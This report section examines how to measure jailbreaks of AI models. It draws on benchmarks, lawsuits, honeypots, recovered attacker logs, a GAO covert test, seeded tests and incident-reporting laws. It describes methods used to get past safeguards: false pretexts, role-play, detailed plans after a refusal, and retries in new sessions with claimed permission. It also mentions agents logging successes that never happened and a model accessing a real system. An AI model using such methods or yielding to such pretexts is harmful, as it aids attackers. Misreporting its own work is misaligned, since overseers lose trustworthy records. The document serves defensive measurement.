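According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced a jailbreak benchmark derived from StrongREJECT, an older public test, with conversations in which an attacker can respond to the model and change strategy. It based these conversations on exercises in which testers try to break its models. The new tests include attacks that span several messages, which JailbreaksOverTime left out.

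By September 2026, OpenAI was also using AI models to write its fixed set of jailbreaks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data. This helps check for the feedback loop, because a model that had learned to refuse only the attacks in its training should do worse on that half.

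Machine-written prompts have their own selection bias, since they show what an attacker model can find when told to defeat GPT models. People committing fraud may use quite different methods. OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models and says those models' results on them don't represent their performance on real traffic.

Testing models only on attacks that defeated an older model can exaggerate progress. If two equally safe models each fail against an independent random 10% of attacks, and testers keep only the attacks that defeat the older model, the older model will fail against all of them and the newer one against about 10%. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra also did better than earlier models against separate attackers that could adapt over several messages, so this effect probably doesn't explain all of its improvement.

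OpenAI has data for a more representative test. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took anonymised conversations typical of recent use, had the new model write the last answer in each, and automatically checked the results. It estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply with its harassment policy, which means about one in 2,100 would violate it. That rate includes violations whether or not the user tried a jailbreak, and OpenAI warns that real use changes over time. Outsiders can't make even this estimate, because they have no comparable sample of conversations.

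### What these datasets are good for

These datasets can still be useful for comparing defences. If two filters face the same prompts on the same model, a difference in their results must come from the filters, even if the prompts are old or unusual. *TERM* gives this reason for using the same attacks against every defence. Shared datasets also let other researchers repeat a test, which they can't do with a company's private logs. People reuse old jailbreaks, so a developer should want to know whether a new filter has stopped catching them.

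Such a comparison still depends on how the researchers define success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, tested eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into less common languages ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but ranked last, at 2.7%, when a language model judged the answers by StrongREJECT's instructions. In most of the supposed successes that the researchers reviewed for one model, it had only translated the request back into English.

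The number of attempts allowed also affects the results. One attack that rewrites requests beat an attack using fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points. After researchers limited both to five answers, which also meant cutting the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. A comparison is fair only if the attacks or defences have similar resources, which a shared set of prompts doesn't guarantee.

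The allowed rate of false alarms can also change how detectors rank. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues on Llama 3, MTK caught an average of 74% of attacks across 12 kinds when it could flag about 5% of harmless prompts, and a simpler detector caught 68%. With a limit of 1%, MTK caught 17% and the simpler detector 42%. A company with millions of harmless users would probably care more about the stricter limit.

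Researchers also have to set that limit using realistic conversations. Tehabsim and colleagues chose MTK's threshold using tidy, specially written instructions. At that threshold, MTK should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts, but it flagged 12% to 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. Public chat logs were useful for this test because they contain ordinary people's untidy requests, and measuring false alarms doesn't require the logs to include skilled attackers.

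The averages give all 12 kinds of attack equal weight, although attackers almost certainly don't use them equally often. An overall detection rate would require weighting each kind by its share of real attacks, which none of these datasets provides. For MTK on Llama 2 at the 5% setting, that rate could be anywhere from 3%, if every attacker translated requests into Zulu, to 96%, if they all used prompts like those collected in the wild.

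## Independent evidence and ways to measure what is missed

Some evidence about jailbreaks comes from lawsuits, decoy servers, logs that attackers left unprotected and tests by government auditors. This evidence doesn't depend on what attackers post or which cases an AI company includes in its threat reports. These sources have their own biases, and none of them shows how many attacks a provider misses. Measuring that requires testing the provider's monitoring directly.

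### Stolen accounts in court

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images on the Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 stole the keys from several customers and produced thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent.

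The stolen keys got the group into the service, but the service's filters could still block their requests. According to the complaint, the group's software tried to stop the service from rewriting users' prompts and reported when a filter rejected one. These reports helped the group work out how to get around the filters. The case therefore involves both a stolen account and a way of defeating safeguards, and an analyst who recorded only one attack route per case would have to omit one of them.

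Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a network of creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made images with them. Microsoft left the prompts and images out of its court filings to avoid spreading harmful material, so readers can't tell what kind of wording got past the filters or whether it would work on other services.

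A lawsuit is only partly independent evidence, because the company decides whether to sue and the complaint gives only the company's side. The company also has to be able to find the defendants, so more careful groups are less likely to be sued. Members of the group in this case kept code in public repositories, and one had apparently leaked his own first name.

The complaint covers seven alleged users, but someone who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the group's proxy servers had more than 3,500. If that unverified figure is right, the complaint covers at most 0.2% of that server's users. Three of the seven didn't appear to have made any prohibited content, so a confirmed case of a stolen account doesn't always involve a jailbreak.

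### Decoy servers and hijacked models

Security researchers can also observe attackers by setting up a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract them. In summer 2026, the security company Symantec ran one that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen API keys or searching for exposed configuration files.

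One group sent the decoy its entire working prompt, expecting a real model to carry it out. In the prompt, the group instructed the model to find new targets, steal data and install software for mining cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The prompt also combined two familiar types of jailbreak, a false pretext that presented the theft of passwords and keys as ordinary development work and a role-play that cast the model as a companion who would betray the user by refusing.

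The group had not posted or sold this jailbreak, and finding it didn't depend on an AI company noticing it. A decoy also records everything sent to it, so its owner doesn't have to guess how many requests the monitoring missed. But it attracts only attackers who look for other people's models. Someone with a paid account or a stolen identity has no reason to connect to it, and skilled attackers may recognise a decoy and leave. Symantec's decoy also didn't run the instructions, so it couldn't show whether the jailbreak would have worked.

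Investigators can collect similar evidence after a real hijacking. Markovic notes that using somebody else's model protects the attacker from bans and makes the victim pay for the usage. An unexpected bill may alert the victim, but a thief who uses little computing power could go unnoticed for months. Victims who do notice can't tell investigators how the thief got past the safeguards unless they kept the prompts.

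### Logs that attackers left behind

In February 2026, an Israeli start-up called Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to attack several Mexican government bodies. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit was testing new ways to observe hackers when it found long, publicly accessible conversations with Claude.

The user told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty. Claude became suspicious when the user added rules about deleting logs, and pointed out that an honest tester would need to document the work. The user then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan to follow, which got past the safeguards. An analyst who read only the first messages would probably classify the method as a false pretext, although the pretext alone had not worked.

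Other organisations confirmed some parts of Gambit's account and disputed others. Anthropic said that the hacker kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked, and that Claude still refused some requests during the attacks. Gambit said that ChatGPT gave the hacker further advice, whereas OpenAI said its tools refused requests that broke its policies. They could both be right if the requests ChatGPT answered looked harmless. Gambit also reported the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, but Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no recent breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had entered its systems. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to seek attention. The evidence for how the hacker persuaded Claude is stronger than the evidence for how much damage followed.

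Recovered logs can also show retries that other records would miss. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes an intrusion in which Claude stopped because it was working on a live system without confirmed permission. The attacker opened a new session, claimed to have permission and repeated the request, and Claude complied. A dataset that stored the two sessions separately would contain one refusal and one success, with nothing linking them.

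When AI agents carry out an attack, they may also write much of the record of it. In September 2026, Gambit recovered a server that someone was using to attack online retailers. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) counts 105 attack projects over six days and at least 27 companies compromised to some degree. The report distinguishes stolen data found on the server, break-ins that Gambit confirmed on live websites, and claims in the agents' own logs. Those claims need separate checks because an agent can record a success that never happened.

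Two exposures involve The Gentlemen, a group that supplies ransomware to partners called affiliates. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen* reports that part of the group's internal chat briefly appeared on an underground forum. The threat intelligence company KELA (2026) found that one member had shared an uncensored version of the Chinese model Qwen in those chats. Providers of hosted models could not have seen anyone use it, though sharing the model doesn't prove that anyone did.

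In October, the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of The Gentlemen and another group, INC. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the servers held 8,257 AI messages. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) puts the number of targeted organisations at about 62. Even 8,257 messages could reflect the habits of only a few people.

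The logs that Cisco Talos studied come from a wider range of users. Some claimed to own their targets or to be taking part in a hacking competition or bug bounty. Others wrote blanket permissions into files for the AI tool to consult later, and one group avoided refusals by describing its tasks in neutral language. Some claims of a legitimate purpose were true, because some users really were looking for flaws to report. In one case Talos recovered the attacker's instruction files but no conversation, so it could list 121 commands that the AI had advance permission to run but could not tell whether the model had ever objected.

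False claims of permission or purpose appear in the Talos logs, both Gambit cases involving Claude, and the Symantec decoy. This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between papers that all used JailbreakChat, because the three companies collected their evidence separately. But they studied similar attackers, most of whom were breaking into computers and all of whom exposed their work by mistake. Someone who uses a chatbot in a browser to run a romance scam would probably not leave the kind of log that Talos collects.

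### The GAO's covert test

Auditors can avoid depending on attackers' mistakes by making the attempts themselves. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) did this in spring 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used AI platforms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

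Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that the GAO judged usable. The GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The safeguards reacted in every case, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the auditors got past them with common techniques.

The auditors succeeded in all four tests, which is strong evidence that a persistent person could get such help in 2026 without inventing a new method. The tests don't show how often criminals use these techniques. Unlike most criminals, the auditors could keep going after a suspension without fear of arrest, and they consulted experts when choosing the scenarios. A less committed person might also have stopped at the first refusal.

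The test can't be used to rank the companies, because the GAO identified the platforms only by letter and tried each on a single scenario. It also gives only a rough idea of how much the AI helped. The online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms turned it into plans in hours rather than weeks or months. The Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* similarly reports that three platforms gave its testers detailed information on every topic they tried, although people could probably have found it through ordinary research.

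### Planting known attacks

The GAO knew exactly how many attacks it had made. A provider can likewise measure its own detection rate by running a seeded test. It plants a known number of attacks among ordinary conversations, without telling the staff who monitor them, and counts how many the staff find.

If they find 35 of 100 planted attacks, the estimated detection rate is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 45%. If the provider has also found 700 real attacks of the same kind, dividing 700 by the detection rate gives an estimated total of 2,000, or between about 1,600 and 2,700 given the uncertainty in the rate. This range is much narrower than those based on a guessed detection rate.

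Attacks that are hard to detect require larger tests. If staff find 5 of 100 planted attacks, the interval for the detection rate runs from about 2% to 11%, so ten real detections could represent 90 to 460 attacks. If the provider plants 1,000 and staff find 50, the range narrows to about 150 to 260. Chance variation in the ten detections would widen both ranges.

An overall rate can mislead if the planted attacks don't resemble the real mix. Suppose the 100 attacks are 50 copied public prompts, of which staff find 34, and 50 private jailbreaks, of which they find one. The overall rate is still 35%. But if private jailbreaks make up 90% of real attacks, the provider is catching only about 9%. It should therefore report a separate rate for each route, because correcting the public record with the selection formula requires those rates.

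A test team can plant only the methods it knows. Adding methods from bug bounties, government testers and recovered logs would broaden the test, but the result would still apply only to attacks similar to those planted. The surrounding behaviour also has to be realistic, because a planted jailbreak from a new account may be easier to notice than the same jailbreak hidden in a real customer's traffic, where Storm-2139 operated.

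The provider should also record how far each planted attack gets in the review process. A filter may flag a conversation that no investigator opens, or an investigator may open it and judge it harmless. These failures need different remedies, but a single detection rate would not distinguish between them.

### Auditing conversations that nobody flagged

In an audit, reviewers read a random sample of conversations that the monitoring system did not flag and count the jailbreaks among them. This can reveal attacks that the test team would not have thought to plant.

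If reviewers find no jailbreaks in 10,000 unflagged conversations, the 3/n rule still allows a frequency of up to about 0.03%. On a service with 100 million unflagged conversations, that would be up to 30,000 missed jailbreaks. If the monitoring system had caught 10,000 jailbreaks, its detection rate could be as low as 25%. Reviewers would have to read 100,000 unflagged conversations without finding a jailbreak to lower the limit to 3,000 missed jailbreaks.

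Finding a few jailbreaks would also leave a wide range. Two in 10,000 conversations would give an estimate of 20,000 on the whole service, with a 95% interval of about 2,400 to 72,000. These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every jailbreak they read. If they recognise half, the estimates and limits double. A false pretext can be especially hard to recognise, because the reviewer often can't check whether the user really owns the server.

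Providers could sample more heavily where they expect problems, such as conversations that narrowly avoided a filter, and then adjust for the uneven sampling. This would find more jailbreaks for the same effort, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty about ordinary-looking conversations, which may include the best pretexts. Suppose 1 million of the 100 million conversations look risky, and reviewers read 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the rest. Even if they find no jailbreaks in the second sample, the 99 million ordinary-looking conversations could contain about 59,000.

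An audit of single conversations also misses attackers who split a job across several accounts or companies. Reviewers could instead sample accounts and read all the activity in each, but this would take longer and intrude further on users' privacy.

Existing privacy rules may prevent such an audit. In its 2025 complaint, Microsoft said that human reviewers on the Azure OpenAI Service could read prompts and answers only after the monitoring system had flagged them. The company kept this material for up to 30 days, and approved customers could turn storage off. These limits protect customers' confidential data, but they also prevent human reviewers from seeing the unflagged conversations needed to measure what the system missed. An automated reviewer could read them, but if it resembled the original detector, it would probably miss many of the same attacks.

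### Comparing lists of attackers

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Analysts could apply this method, called capture-recapture, to two separately compiled lists of attackers.

Suppose company A knows of 60 attackers, company B knows of 40, and 12 appear on both lists. Company A has found 12 of B's 40, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all attackers, the total is 60 ÷ 0.30 = 200. The general formula is:

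*estimated total = (number on the first list × number on the second list) ÷ number on both*

| | On B's list | Not on B's list |
|---|---|---|
| On A's list | 12 | 48 |
| Not on A's list | 28 | 112 (estimated) |

Together, the two companies know of 88 attackers, so the estimate implies that there are another 112 that neither has found. Because the overlap is so small, the total could range from roughly 120 to 270 due to chance alone.

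The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change an attacker's chance of appearing on the other. Careless attackers may be easy for both companies to find, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Tips between companies, such as OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan propagandist, have the same effect. If six of the 12 shared attackers are on B's list only because A reported them, removing those six from B's list raises the estimate from 200 to 340.

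Other mistakes push the estimate up. Company B may know an attacker under a different name, so analysts miss the overlap. Many attackers may also use only one company's models, so the two lists cover partly different populations.

Capture-recapture can't count attackers who have no chance of appearing on either list. If there are another 300 whom neither company could ever discover, the estimate stays at 200 although the true total is 500. A third list could help analysts check whether the first two are related, but it wouldn't reveal people who avoid all three. The method is therefore more useful for setting a plausible minimum than for estimating the total number of private jailbreaks.

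Recovered logs could provide a more independent second list. If security companies identified 40 attackers from exposed servers, an AI company could check how many it had flagged before anyone told it about them. Finding 12 would suggest that it detects about 30% of attackers of that kind. Since these attackers were careless enough to expose their servers, the rate for careful ones would probably be lower. The public account of the Mexican case doesn't make clear whether Anthropic had noticed the hacker before Gambit contacted it, but Anthropic could answer that without revealing any prompts.

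### What providers have published

No major AI company appears to have published results from a seeded test, a human audit of unflagged conversations or a capture-recapture study that would show how many jailbreaks it misses. OpenAI's estimate of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would break its harassment policy comes closest, but it doesn't separate jailbreaks from other violations.

Another review shows that companies can search very large numbers of records. Waqas (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review* that Anthropic examined 481 million transcripts after learning that Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed a real system. The transcripts came from tests of its models, so the review didn't measure jailbreaks by customers. An earlier review had missed the incident, which shows why a company should test its search method on known examples before relying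 on a search that finds nothing.

Companies may have run the relevant tests privately and withheld the results to protect their reputations. A common test run by an independent body would make results easier to compare and reduce the reputational risk of publishing first.

### Access for outside researchers

Outsiders who test safeguards without permission take legal and practical risks. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft sued under US laws against computer intrusion and the circumvention of technical protections, and listed getting around content filters among the defendants' acts. The group had also used stolen keys, which makes its position very different from that of a researcher with a paid account. Even so, a cautious university lawyer might advise a researcher against such testing because it is unclear where a court would draw the line.

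The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people with computer intrusion for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account, and testing whether a chatbot will write propaganda may not count as security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers and protect them from suspension. Bug bounties give some researchers permission to test, but often require secrecy.

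Legal protection would produce more tests like the GAO's. Those tests alone wouldn't reveal detection rates, because a tester sees a refusal or a ban but not a silent flag in the provider's system. The provider or an independent auditor would have to compare the provider's records with the tester's list of attacks. The auditor could do this without seeing any other user's conversations.

Random audits are harder to reconcile with privacy, since people tell chatbots about illnesses, relationships and trade secrets. A sample of 10,000 from 100 million conversations would expose only one conversation in 10,000, but the users in that sample would not have agreed to have theirs read. Auditors could read the conversations on the provider's premises, with names removed, and take away only the totals. Asking for volunteers would be more respectful, but few criminals would volunteer, so the sample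 would underrepresent them.

The tests could also help attackers. Someone could steal a library of 100 working jailbreaks and use it, and planted requests could make a model produce dangerous information. Testers can reduce the second risk by using harmless questions that trigger the same safeguards. They can also publish wide ranges instead of exact detection rates, such as that a provider catches between a quarter and half of false pretexts. That range would be useful to policymakers but wouldn't help anyone write a pretext.

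### What companies must report by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The law covers four kinds of incident: harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury resulting from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape oversight.

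Jailbreaks aren't a separate category, so misuse through one would usually have to count as harm from a catastrophic risk. That requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few specified ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

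The cases described above would almost certainly fall outside this definition. Storm-2139 made abusive images and stole customers' keys, not a model's weights. In the Mexican case, a person was directing Claude, and nobody has reported deaths or damage on the required scale. The GAO's plans harmed no one, and even if someone had used its bomb plan to kill more than 50 people, the developer might not have had to report it, because a conventional explosive isn't one of the listed weapons.

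New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers only 72 hours to report incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model as incidents if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. That could have covered some serious jailbreaks before anyone was hurt. Later amendments largely adopted California's definitions, so most jailbreaks will probably fall outside the New York law too.

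The public will see little of what companies do report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Voluntary databases are a weak substitute. Krawczyk and colleagues found only ten incident reports on the AI Vulnerability Database's website. They also noted that contributors to the larger AI Incident Database inconsistently fill in optional details, such as the attacker's intent.

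Broader definitions would bring in more cases, but companies could still report only the incidents they detect. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that notices fewer attacks has fewer to report. A duty to run seeded tests and give the results to a regulator would apply equally to companies regardless of how many attacks they find.
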